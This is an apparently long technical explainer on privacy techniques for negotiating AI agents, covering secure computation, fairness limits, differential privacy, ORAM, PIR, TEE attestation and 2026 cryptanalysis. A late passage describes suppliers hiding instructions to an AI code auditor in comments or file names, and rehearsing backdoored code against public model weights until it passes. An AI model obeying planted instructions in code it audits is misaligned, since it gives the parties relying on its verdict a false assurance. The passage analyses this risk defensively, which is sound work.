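The guarantee in the bottom row of the table is called *security with abort*. In the price comparison, the buyer decodes the result first and then tells the seller. The seller can prevent a lie by asking for the output label itself, because the buyer holds only one of the two labels and can't guess the other. But the seller can't force the buyer to answer. A refusal does little harm if only one party is supposed to get a result, but when two parties exchange signatures on a contract, it could leave one of them bound and the other free.

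A coin toss shows why the problem is hard to remove. Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent toss a coin over a network to decide which firm pays for shipping. The buyer commits to a random bit, the supplier sends a random bit, and the buyer opens its commitment. The XOR of the two bits decides who pays. The buyer knows the outcome before it opens the commitment, so if it has lost, it can pretend that the connection failed. The supplier's best response is to toss a coin of its own. The buyer then wins half of the first tosses and half of the remaining cases, or 75% overall.

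*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that every two-party protocol has this weakness to some degree. Consider a protocol with $r$ rounds, in each of which A sends a message and then B does. At every point, each party has a fallback bit that it would output if the other party quit. Let $a_i$ be A's fallback just before it sends its message in round $i$, and let $b_{i-1}$ and $b_i$ be B's fallbacks before and after that message arrives. At the start, the fallbacks are independent fair bits, so they agree with probability 1/2. At the end, they must agree with probability 1. The protocol's $2r$ messages must close this gap of 1/2, so at least one message raises the probability of agreement by $1/(4r)$ or more.

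Suppose that A sends this message and wants B to output 0. A looks at its own fallback. If it is 0, A sends the message and then quits, and B outputs $b_i$. If it is 1, A quits without sending, and B outputs $b_{i-1}$. A could aim for 1 in the same way. The biases of these two attacks add up to

$$\Pr[a_i = b_i] - \Pr[a_i = b_{i-1}],$$

which is exactly how much the message raises the probability of agreement. At least one of the attacks therefore has a bias of $1/(8r)$ or more. Cleve's full theorem also covers fallbacks that are biased from the start and parties that agree only with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. It puts the bias at no less than $\varepsilon/(4r+1)$.

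The attacker only follows the protocol and stops early, so no hardness assumption can rule the attack out. Adding rounds lowers Cleve's bound slowly. Two parties that always agree would need 125,000 rounds to bring it below one in a million, which would take nearly two hours on a link with a 50-millisecond round trip. The bound extends to larger groups in which half the parties may cheat, because two programs can each simulate half of the group. Cleve also gave a protocol that takes the majority of $r$ separate tosses. A party that quits can spoil only one toss, which matters only in a near tie, so the bias is around $1/\sqrt{r}$. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the best protocols stayed near that level for more than two decades.

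No method can make every two-party computation fair, because a coin toss is the XOR of two random bits and two parties cannot toss a coin fairly. Some functions can still be computed fairly. In 2008, Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell showed that two parties can compare numbers from a small range with complete fairness, in a number of rounds that grows with the range. The buyer and the seller could therefore find out whether 70 exceeds 55 without either being able to learn the answer and withhold it from the other.

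Larger groups can require *identifiable abort*, which means that if cheaters stop the computation, all honest parties learn the identity of at least one of them. The honest parties can then expel that party, withhold its deposit and start again. With $t$ cheaters, they need at most $t$ restarts. Identifiable abort doesn't restore fairness, because the expelled party may already have seen the result, and its accomplices may choose new inputs for the next run. It also requires a network with reliable deadlines, since otherwise an honest agent with a slow connection looks like one that has quit. It adds little between two agents, because the honest one already knows who stopped, though it may not be able to prove this to a court.

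### Running many protocols at once

The basic definition of security considers one protocol running alone. Ran Canetti proved in 2000 that a protocol satisfying this definition remains secure as a step in a larger one if no other messages are in transit while it runs. This condition fails when a purchasing agent negotiates with forty suppliers at once.

Suppose a dishonest supplier takes part in two sealed auctions at the same time. In the first, an honest rival commits to a bid. The dishonest supplier copies the commitment and submits it as its own bid in the second. When the rival opens its commitment, the dishonest supplier copies the opening too. It has matched a bid it could not read when it submitted the copy, although nobody broke the commitment in either auction.

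Canetti's *universal composability*, from 2001, is a stricter definition that rules this out. A protocol that meets it behaves like the trusted helper whatever else runs alongside it. Lindell calls it the gold standard but notes that it makes protocols less efficient and requires assumptions about how the system is set up. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed the same year that two parties can't achieve it even for a simple commitment without a trusted setup, such as a public random string that neither chose.

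The need for a setup comes from the simulator, which has to work out what a dishonest agent has committed to while other protocols are running, and so can't rewind the agent and try again. If ordinary messages were enough to do this, a dishonest buyer could run the same program against an honest supplier and learn what the supplier had committed to. The simulator therefore needs an advantage that no real party has. In a proof about Pedersen commitments, for example, the simulator can choose $h = g^x$ itself and then use $x$ to open a commitment to any figure. In a real deployment, everybody has to trust that whoever chose $h$ did not keep $x$. A group with an honest majority and secure channels can do without such a setup.

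### What the result gives away

The trusted helper accepts whatever input a party gives it, including a false emissions figure. Lindell suggests requiring signed inputs and checking the signatures inside the computation, which can make it much less efficient. Other remedies use proofs of where the data came from.

The helper also hands over the agreed result, however revealing it is. In Lindell's example, two people compute the average of their salaries, and each can double it and subtract their own salary to find the other's. The same can happen in bargaining. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree that the protocol will return the midpoint of the buyer's highest price, 70, and the seller's lowest, 55, as a fair price. From the result, 62.5, the buyer can calculate that the seller would have accepted 55.

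Even a one-bit result can expose a private input if a counterpart can request it repeatedly. If the buyer's limit is a whole number between 0 and 127, the seller's agent can find it exactly by running the comparison seven times with invented floors, each chosen to halve the remaining range.

| Floor entered | Is the limit higher? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | Yes | 64–127 |
| 95 | No | 64–95 |
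| 79 | No | 64–79 |
| 71 | No | 64–71 |
| 67 | Yes | 68–71 |
| 69 | Yes | 70–71 |
| 70 | No | 70 |

Each answer halves the range, and $2^7 = 128$, so seven answers always suffice. Every run was perfectly secure by the definition above. The buyer can allow each seller only one comparison, or require the seller to commit to a floor and use it every time, but either measure works only if the seller can't return under another name.

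### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one secret can affect what other people see. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(\theta) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(\theta') \in S] + \delta.$$

Neighbouring inputs are usually two databases that differ in one person's record. If $\varepsilon$ is small, every result is almost equally likely with either input, so an observer learns little about that record. The term $\delta$, normally tiny, allows for rare exceptions.

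The protection comes from random noise, which makes results less accurate. Suppose 100 suppliers want to publish their average emissions, and each figure lies between 0 and 1,000. One supplier can change the average by at most 10. The usual method adds noise with an average size of $10/\varepsilon$, which is 10 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With only two suppliers, the noise for $\varepsilon = 1$ would average 500, which would make the result useless.

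For the yes-or-no comparison, the parties can flip the answer at random with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the answer is right 73% of the time. The values of $\varepsilon$ for separate answers add up, so keeping the total at 1 over seven comparisons would leave each answer right only 54% of the time. Differential privacy suits statistics about large groups much better than a deal between two firms. The parties also have to generate the noise jointly, because anyone who knew it could remove it. In the private negotiation among 17 agents, generating random numbers jointly already used the most resources.

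### Reading a limit from the bargaining

An agent that bargains in the open reveals information through its offers, even if it has proved every fact about its budget in zero knowledge. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent has a secret budget of \$3,000 for health insurance. The agent offers \$2,600, then \$2,850, then \$2,950. The shrinking increases suggest that the budget is close to \$3,000.

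Rani, a researcher at Apple, tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations with limits between \$2,000 and \$8,000. The agent's offer in round $t$ of $T$ was

$$o_t = o_1 + (\theta - o_1)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $o_1$ is the opening offer, $\theta$ is the secret limit and $\alpha$ sets the pace of concessions. Three machine-learning models tried to predict the limit from the course of the negotiation. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 5% of the range, or about \$300. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time.

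As a defence, Rani added random noise to each offer, more in early rounds than near the end, and cut off any offer above the limit.

| | Fixed policy | Randomised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit found by boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Limit found by random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Limit found by neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Agreed price as a share of the limit | 0.890 | 0.908 |

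The attackers' accuracy fell by 43 to 50 percentage points but remained three to four times that of guessing. The models had trained only on the fixed policy. A version that adapted to the noise did slightly better, at 34.1%. Negotiations took 1.43 times as long.

Rani counts the higher price ratio as a small gain in utility. But for a buyer that starts low and raises its offers, it means paying 90.8% of its maximum instead of 89.0%. With the strongest noise in the tests, the attackers' average accuracy fell to 26.5%, and the ratio rose to 0.954. On this reading, protecting its privacy causes the buyer to lose deals and pay higher prices.

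The fixed policy's secret limit was also easy to infer, because its offers reach that limit exactly in the last round. An agent that stopped conceding earlier would probably reveal less, so 83% may overstate the risk for a competent negotiator. But the attackers in the experiment only watched, while a real counterpart could make offers designed to test the limit.

The formal privacy guarantee is much weaker than the measured results suggest. Rani's proof assumes that the agent cuts off its offers at a public ceiling, but in the experiments it cut them off at the secret limit, which can reveal that limit. By Rani's formula, each round adds an $\varepsilon$ equal to the sensitivity divided by the noise. With the stated sensitivity of 1 and noise of 0.05, the last round alone adds 20. This guarantee provides almost no protection, since $e^{20}$ is nearly 500 million.

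Response times can also reveal an agent's limit, for example if the agent takes longer to answer offers close to it. Rani includes timing among the things an attacker can observe, but the defence leaves timing unchanged, and the experiments don't measure how much timing alone reveals. Agents can hide both their offers and the timing by running the whole negotiation as a joint computation on a fixed schedule and revealing only the final terms. Those terms may still reveal a limit, as the midpoint price did.

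### Hardness assumptions in December 2026

Most of these guarantees also depend on mathematical problems staying hard, and confidence in some of them weakened in 2026. AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a joint statement by US agencies that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

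Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so better software can't repair them. The companies haven't named the affected systems or published their methods, but they say the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, don't share the weaknesses. They now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

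If Prince is right, this matters a great deal for joint computation, because Paillier encryption, like RSA, is secure only if factoring is hard, and Pedersen commitments and many oblivious transfers use elliptic curves. Suppose the buyer and the seller compared their prices with a garbled circuit and RSA-based oblivious transfer, and the buyer kept the messages. If the buyer later breaks RSA, it can recover both labels for each of its input wires, evaluate the old circuit with any limit it likes, and find the seller's floor in seven tries. Pedersen commitments would no longer be binding, though old ones would still hide their contents.

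The lattice problems behind most post-quantum standards and homomorphic encryption also came under attack. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for certain problems on *module lattices*, which have extra algebraic structure that makes schemes faster. Its running time grows only quasi-polynomially, far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, concludes that the attack is nowhere near practical against NIST's standards, since even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The group expects improvements soon and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its results strengthen the case for those lattices. CIRG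 also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems.

Homomorphic encryption may be more exposed to the new algorithm than NIST's standards are, because the algorithm gains its advantage as the degree $n$ of each structured component grows. NIST's schemes keep $n$ at 256 and become stronger by adding components. CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted neural networks, typically uses a single component with $n$ in the tens of thousands. CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation the attack would need at such sizes, and it is not known whether the attack can be made to threaten schemes that use them.

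A more sweeping claim has not held up so far. In August, Daniel Simon, a well-known quantum algorithms researcher, posted a draft with a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that rules out his approach. Simon revised his paper in October, but the three have not withdrawn their theorem.

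Garbled circuits mainly need a good symmetric cipher, usually AES. In July, Anthropic published attacks on a reduced version of AES and on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data. The HAWK attack recovered a secret key in under four hours on one server, but only for a small challenge version of the scheme.

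A scheme can also fail while the problem it relies on remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to search published designs for errors and found eight that fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their claims. In all eight, the error was in the construction, not in the hardness assumption. One was a lattice-based commitment that its owner could open to every possible message.

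Secret sharing with an honest majority is secure without assuming that any problem is hard to compute, but it requires private channels between the parties. Agents on the internet create those channels with encryption, often using keys agreed through elliptic curves. An eavesdropper that records the traffic and later breaks the key exchange can collect all the shares and add them up to recover the secret. To prevent this, agents have to move their channels to post-quantum encryption before they send anything that must stay secret for years.

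## Hiding which data a computation reads

Encrypted records can still leak information through the order in which a program reads them. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk et al., 2012) cites an attack on an encrypted email archive in which an observer could infer as much as 80% of the search queries from the accesses alone. An AI agent that looks things up in its long-term memory has the same problem. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) points out that the records an agent fetches resemble the question it is working on, so knowing which records it fetched reveals nearly as much as reading the question.

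A binary search shows how addresses reveal data. Suppose the supplier keeps 15 encrypted orders on a rented server, sorted by ascending value in slots 1 to 15. To find an order of a certain value, its agent reads the middle slot, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. If the server sees reads of slots 8, 12, 10 and 11, it can conclude without decrypting anything that the agent wanted the order in slot 11, the fifth largest.

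### Oblivious programs

*TENNOR* (2026), which presents a system for running neural networks privately, gives the usual definition that a computation is oblivious if any two inputs of the same length produce memory access patterns that no feasible computation can tell apart. The program's branches, the number of times its loops run and the positions it reads must therefore not depend on secret data. The supplier's agent could do this by reading all 15 slots in order for every search and keeping only the record it needs. But with a million orders, each search would read a million records.

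The definition compares only inputs of equal length, so an oblivious program's running time can still reveal how much data it processes. A scan that stopped as soon as it found its record would reveal the record's position, so the scan has to continue to the end. Some processor instructions also take longer for certain values, and an observer can see when requests arrive and how many arrive. Stefanov and colleagues leave timing out of their security definition, as earlier work on the subject did.

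### Path ORAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) avoids the full scan by moving records around as the client uses them. In Path ORAM, the server stores a binary tree. Each node is a *bucket* with room for usually four encrypted blocks of data, and dummy blocks fill the empty places. The client keeps a *position map*, which assigns every block to a random leaf of the tree, and a *stash*, a small local store for blocks that don't fit in the tree. A block is always either in the stash or on the path from the root to its leaf.

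Take a tree with four leaves, numbered 0 to 3, and a client that wants block 7, which the map assigns to leaf 2.

1. The client looks up leaf 2 in the map and immediately assigns block 7 to a new random leaf, say 0.
2. It reads all three buckets on the path from the root to leaf 2, decrypts them and puts the real blocks in its stash.
3. It reads block 7 or changes it.
4. It refills the same three buckets from the leaf upwards, placing each block from the stash as deep as that block's own leaf allows. The paths to leaves 0 and 2 share only the root, so block 7 goes into the root bucket, or stays in the stash if the root is full. The client adds dummies, encrypts everything afresh and writes the path back.

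Whether the client is reading or writing a block, the server sees it read and rewrite one random path. If the client wants block 7 again, the server sees the path to leaf 0, which is just as random and has no visible connection to the earlier one. Without the new assignment in step 1, repeated requests for a popular block would all show the same path.

With $2^{20}$ blocks, about a million, the tree has 21 levels, so each access reads 21 buckets, or 84 blocks, and writes 84 blocks back. If a block is 4 KB, the client transfers 672 KB to use one block, compared with 4 GB for reading the whole store. The tree has room for eight times as many blocks as it holds, but Stefanov and colleagues found in experiments that a tree with one level fewer, and half the space, also works.

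The position map takes about 2.5 MB. A client without that much memory can keep the map in a second, smaller ORAM on the server, and that ORAM's map in a third, but each extra ORAM adds a round trip. The stash stays small. For buckets of five blocks, Stefanov and colleagues proved that the chance of more than 100 blocks being left in the stash after any given series of accesses is less than one in $10^{21}$. Their choice of four blocks per bucket is based on experiments.

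### The logarithmic lower bound

Oded Goldreich proposed ORAM in 1987 as a protection against software piracy, and he and Rafail Ostrovsky published the full theory in 1996. Their construction multiplied a program's running time by a factor on the order of $\log^3 N$ for a memory of $N$ blocks. They also proved that this factor must be at least on the order of $\log N$ for schemes that move whole blocks without re-encoding them and whose security doesn't rest on a hardness assumption. Elette Boyle and Moni Naor later showed that proving the same bound without the restriction on encoding would require solving a long-standing problem about sorting circuits.

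Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, avoided that obstacle in 2018 by considering only *online* ORAMs, which must handle each request as it arrives, as most applications require. Their proof arranges a long sequence of requests as the leaves of a binary tree. If the requests under any node's left branch write random data and those under its right branch read the same data back, the client's own memory is too small to hold the data, so the right half must access many server cells that the left half was the last to access.

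The server can count such accesses. If the count were much lower for some other sequence of requests, the server could tell the two sequences apart, so the count must be high for every sequence. The same holds at every node, and each access counts at only one node. Since the tree has about $\log n$ levels, each request requires on the order of $\log n$ accesses on average.

Path ORAM already matched this bound for blocks of at least about $\log^2 N$ bits. Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, in *OptORAMa*, matched it for small blocks too, but they warn of "huge constants", so the result matters mainly for theory. *Oblivious RAM with Worst-Case Logarithmic Overhead* achieves logarithmic overhead for every access, not just on average. Jacob, Larsen and Nielsen (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Oblivious Data Structures*, proved a logarithmic bound even for structures as restricted as stacks and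 queues. The bound assumes that the server only stores data, so schemes in which the server also computes can use less communication.

### Private information retrieval

ORAM hides how a client uses its own data. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets an agent look up a firm in another party's database, such as a register of safety certificates, without revealing which firm it is checking. Benny Chor, Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan introduced PIR in 1995.

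The simplest scheme uses two servers with identical copies of the database. Suppose it has four records, 0110, 1011, 0011 and 1100, and the agent wants the third. It tosses a coin for each record to choose a random set, say records 1, 3 and 4, and sends this list to server A. It sends server B the same list with record 3 switched from in to out, leaving records 1 and 4. Each server returns the XOR of the records on its list:

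$$\begin{aligned} \text{A: } & 0110 \oplus 0011 \oplus 1100 = 1001 \\ \text{B: } & 0110 \oplus 1100 = 1010 \end{aligned}$$

The agent computes $1001 \oplus 1010 = 0011$, which is record 3, because every other record cancels out. Each server has seen only a random set, so it couldn't work out which record the agent wanted even with unlimited computing power. If the two servers compare lists, however, they can identify the record immediately. For a million records, each list takes about 128 KB, and later schemes need much less.

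With a single server, unconditional privacy is possible only if the server sends the whole database. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed in 1997 that the server can send less if privacy rests on the assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. With homomorphic encryption, for example, the agent can send an encrypted 1 for the record it wants and an encrypted 0 for every other record. The server multiplies each record by its encrypted number and adds up the results, which gives an encryption of the wanted record. *PIR-RAG* (2025) groups documents by topic and retrieves a whole group for a language model with one such calculation.

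The server still has to process every record, because if it skipped record 7, it would learn that the agent didn't want record 7. Preprocessing can move this work earlier. In one approach, the agent reads the whole database once and stores the XORs of many random sets of about a thousand records each. To fetch record 3 later, it picks a stored set that contains record 3, replaces that record with a random one whose value it already knows, and asks the server for the XOR of the new set. The agent can then calculate record 3, and the server has read only about a thousand records out of a million.

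PIR protects only the agent that asks. Unlike oblivious transfer, it doesn't stop the agent from learning other records, so it suits a public register better than a supplier's confidential books. Basic PIR also doesn't let the agent check that the answer is correct. A malicious server could corrupt one record and watch whether the agent complains, which would reveal whether the agent had asked for that record.

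### Algorithms and languages with fixed access patterns

Some tasks have algorithms that are oblivious from the start. A sorting network compares fixed pairs of positions in a fixed order and puts the smaller number first. For four numbers, the pairs are (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4) and (2,3):

| Positions compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | 30, 12, 25, 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 12, 30, 25, 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 12, 30, 7, 25 |
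| 1 and 3 | 7, 30, 12, 25 |
| 2 and 4 | 7, 25, 12, 30 |
| 2 and 3 | 7, 12, 25, 30 |

The program reads and rewrites both positions at every step, whether or not it swaps them, so an observer sees the same pattern of reads and writes for any four numbers. The bitonic network, a common design for larger lists, needs about 110 million comparisons for a million numbers, compared with about 20 million for an ordinary sort. Some tasks don't require a full sort. Asharov and colleagues found an oblivious method that moves all marked items to the front of a list in time proportional to its length.

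Programmers can easily introduce leaks by accident, and some languages check for them automatically. *Efficient Oblivious Database Joins* (2020), a paper on combining two tables without revealing which rows match, uses a type system that labels every variable as public or secret. The checker rejects any program that uses a secret variable as a position in an array. For example, if $s$ is a secret bit, a program cannot choose between two values by reading position $s$, but it can read both values and select one by arithmetic.

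Path ORAM would fail this check too, because it uses a secret leaf number as an address. That is safe only because the number is random and the client replaces it after one use. *A Language for Probabilistically Oblivious Computation* (2017) extends the approach to programs that depend on randomness in this way.

### Hiding a language model's lookups

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces and looks them up in tables. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, on a tokenizer in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read. The attackers used only the memory addresses the tokenizer accessed to reconstruct prompts with more than 90% similarity to the originals.

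When Lee and colleagues put the tables in an ORAM similar to Path ORAM, the tokenizer ran 19.3 times slower, and the wait for the first word of the answer roughly tripled. They then tried an older design, square-root ORAM, which stores the table in a secret random order. Each lookup scans a small stash of entries already used and reads one new slot, which is a dummy if the entry was in the stash. Without counting reshuffling, this made the tokenizer 3.6 times slower. The program also has to reshuffle the whole table regularly with a bitonic network, which brought the total slowdown to 114 times.

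Because the tables never change, Lee and colleagues could keep 26 to 40 copies, each in a different order, and reshuffle the used ones in the background. For three of the four models tested, this added no delay for prompts of 100,000 words, though at 2,000 words the wait for the first word still about doubled. The fourth, a small model, processed prompts faster than the system could reshuffle the copies, so its wait remained 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. The extra copies take 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory.

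The length of the prompt remains visible. In a test with 20,000 real prompts, an attacker who had the full list and saw only a prompt's length could narrow it down to the equivalent of about 46 candidates. Seeing the exact number of lookups would reduce this to about three, so the system adds dummy lookups to bring the number of candidates back to about 46. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, the length alone leaves about two. Real attackers rarely have such a list, but an agent that sends standard forms or templates could be exposed this way.

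### Hiding an agent's memory and searches

Kaviani and colleagues built Opal to store an assistant's memory of its user's emails, messages and meetings. An agent usually follows links from one record to another, and an observer could see the number of steps, which depends on the question. Opal keeps a compact index of people, sources and dates inside a TEE, narrows the search there, and then fetches a fixed number of records through an ORAM on an ordinary disk. They compare Opal with a design that loads a user's entire memory into the TEE for every request.

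| | No hiding of accesses | Opal | Load everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 2.02 s | 2.27 s | 4.56 s |
| Storing a new item | About 0.36 s | 0.48 s | 6.53 s |
| Traffic per question, 524,000 entries | – | 11.6 MiB | 4.51 GiB |
| Infrastructure for a million users, per year | – | \$1.72 million | \$32.07 million |

Hiding the accesses added only about 12% to the total time for questions, because the language model itself takes 1.66 seconds. The traffic figure leaves out the ORAM's periodic reshuffling, and the costs are estimates based on synthetic users. The storage provider can still see when a user makes a request, whether it is a question or a new item, and how long the messages are.

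PIR is also now fast enough to search large public collections. In Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues' *PILLAR* (2026), the agent uses each word of its query to work out which table row to request, fetches a fixed number of rows through PIR and ranks the results itself. The fastest version took 0.098 seconds per query on 8.8 million passages, with a simulated network delay of 50 milliseconds per round trip. The best earlier system needed at least 0.293 seconds.

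A slower version scored 0.318 on a measure that reaches 1 if the right passage always comes first. The earlier system scored 0.266, and a non-private search using the same data as that system scored about 0.31. The new version also matches exact words, which the non-private search did not, so the comparison doesn't show that privacy leaves search quality unaffected. The agent must receive the whole collection once during preprocessing, and the proof assumes a semi-honest server. If the agent passes the results to a language model on somebody else's computer, whoever runs that computer can read them.

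For small databases, a full scan may still be better than an ORAM. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that reads every record in a fixed order inside a TEE. The hardware then signs a hash of the scanned records and a fresh number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. A counterpart that trusts the hardware and knows which program was running can use the signature to check that the program read the whole database.

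## Sealed hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a program process private data at nearly ordinary speed on a machine whose operator the data's owner doesn't trust. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, a company that runs such systems, explains that the hardware keeps the host out of the processor's registers and caches and encrypts main memory with a temporary key.

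### From loading a program to sending a secret

A distant agent also needs to know which program is running inside the TEE. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying that program. Suppose the buyer with a limit of 70 and the seller with a floor of 55 agree to compare their prices on a rented server, using a public comparison program.

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it. This hash is the *measurement*.
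2. The program generates a new key pair inside the TEE and publishes only the public key $pk$.
3. The buyer sends a *nonce* $n$, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs a report with a key $K$ that the chip maker has certified:

$$\mathrm{Sign}_K\big(\text{measurement},\ \text{firmware version},\ \text{debug setting},\ H(pk \,\|\, n)\big).$$

5. The buyer checks that the certificates lead back to the chip maker, that the firmware has no known holes, and that debug mode, which would let the host read the memory, is off. It compares the measurement with that of the program it expects, and recomputes the last hash from $pk$ and its own nonce.
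6. If everything matches, the buyer encrypts 70 with $pk$ and sends it.

The nonce stops the host from replaying an old report. Including $pk$ stops the host from pairing a genuine report with its own key.

The reply needs the same protection. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in Venice, a service that resells access to language models in TEEs. The key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrote it every time. Anyone who controlled that server could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

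A program called a key broker can make these checks automatically. Confidential AI gives the example of a developer who licenses an expensive model to a customer, who will run it on their own machines. The customer receives encrypted weights. The broker releases the decryption key only to a TEE with an approved measurement, so the customer can use the model but can't copy it.

### Whom the two agents have to trust

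The seller makes the same checks with its own nonce and sends 55. The program decrypts both numbers, compares them without a garbled circuit or oblivious transfer, and tells both agents that a deal is possible.

*New Privacy Tech Lets Untrusted Parties Compute Together Without Leaking Secrets*, by Brossard, Bryant and colleagues, describes Veracruz, a framework from Arm's research group that extends this to any number of data owners. A public policy sets who supplies data, who receives results and what the program may do. A sandbox usually limits the program to reading its inputs, writing its outputs and generating random numbers. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, neither the auctioneer nor the other bidders learn what a losing bidder offered.

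The agents no longer have to trust each other or the host's software, but they depend on several other parties.

| Trusted party | What it could do, deliberately or by mistake |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a fake processor, or leave a gap in the isolation |
| Firmware authors | Let the host into sealed memory, or sign false reports |
| Authors of the program and its libraries | Leak inputs through the result or a security hole |
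| Attestation service, if there is one | Vouch for a machine that isn't sealed |
| Anyone with physical access | Tamper with the memory or the wiring |

One company may fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, designs the hardware for its Nitro Enclaves and runs the data centres. Brossard and colleagues find Amazon's assurances about its own staff difficult to validate.

The host can also refuse to run the program or deliver its messages. If the seller rents the server, the seller can take the answer and block its delivery to the buyer, so a TEE doesn't by itself restore fairness. The host may learn something from running time, message sizes and the order of memory accesses, unless the program is oblivious.

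### A hash is not a review

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of trusted computing as ensuring that a *correctly constructed* program does what it was told to do. To check that condition, somebody still has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the resulting hash matches the measurement.

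In November 2026, an intruder ran code inside a server of NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference in TEEs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that served its models. The isolation had not failed, but the intruder's code was running inside the isolated environment and could have observed requests in progress, including confidential ones.

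According to Miller, NEAR AI had never set a password on SGLang's administrative functions, and a second flaw let outside requests reach them. The configuration was public. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had flagged the missing password in August but overlooked the two flaws that made an attack possible. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had also missed the flaw in Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review of a component that all three services use. Publishing the code made it possible to find these errors, but few people examined it.

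The measurement usually covers only what the processor loads at launch. Confidential AI found that two different programs running on the same sealed server produced identical attestations, because the paper's system started both programs after the measurement. Without a further check, either program could have fetched the other's secrets.

A similar gap limits mathematical proofs about software. Suppose the supplier proves in zero knowledge that a hidden program with hash $h$ can output only one bit. This doesn't show that the process the buyer is talking to is running that program. An attestation can show this if it includes both $h$ and the key for the current session. However, a program that later loads a plug-in or new settings, or treats incoming data as code, as SGLang did, may behave in ways that neither the proof nor the measurement covers.

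### When the code is secret

Sometimes the program is a trade secret, such as a supplier's pricing formula. The buyer can then learn little more from the hash than whether the program is the same as last time. A hidden program could leak the buyer's limit of 70 to the seller by encoding it in the cents of a suggested price, such as 61.70. A sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the program is allowed to write a price. Brossard and colleagues advise participants who don't trust the program's author to insist on seeing the code before they join. Limiting the output to one bit also helps, since each run can then reveal only one bit through the result.

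Some researchers propose running a language model inside the TEE to audit the supplier's code. The two agents first agree on a model, its instructions and a small controlling program, and the attestation covers all three. The supplier sends its source code in encrypted form. The model answers a fixed question about it, such as whether the price depends on the buyer's limit in any way the parties haven't agreed to. The controlling program then builds and starts that same code. It signs the verdict together with a hash of the build, and the buyer learns the verdict without seeing the pricing formula.

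This makes the audit private and ties it to the running program, but the verdict is only as reliable as the model. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often skipped files even though they had no reason to expect deception. Here the supplier writes the text that the model reads, and may hide instructions to the model in comments or file names. If the model's weights are public, the supplier can also test thousands of versions of a backdoor beforehand and submit one that passes.

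The supplier could commit to its code before the agents choose the auditor at random from several models, which makes rehearsal harder but not impossible. For narrow questions, a conventional checker inside the TEE gives better evidence than a model. For example, the type systems for oblivious programs reject every program that uses a secret as a memory address, however persuasive its comments are. No such checker exists for broad questions, such as whether a pricing formula is fair.

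### Attacks on the hardware

Five published attacks since 2025 have defeated TEEs on servers. Four of them use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

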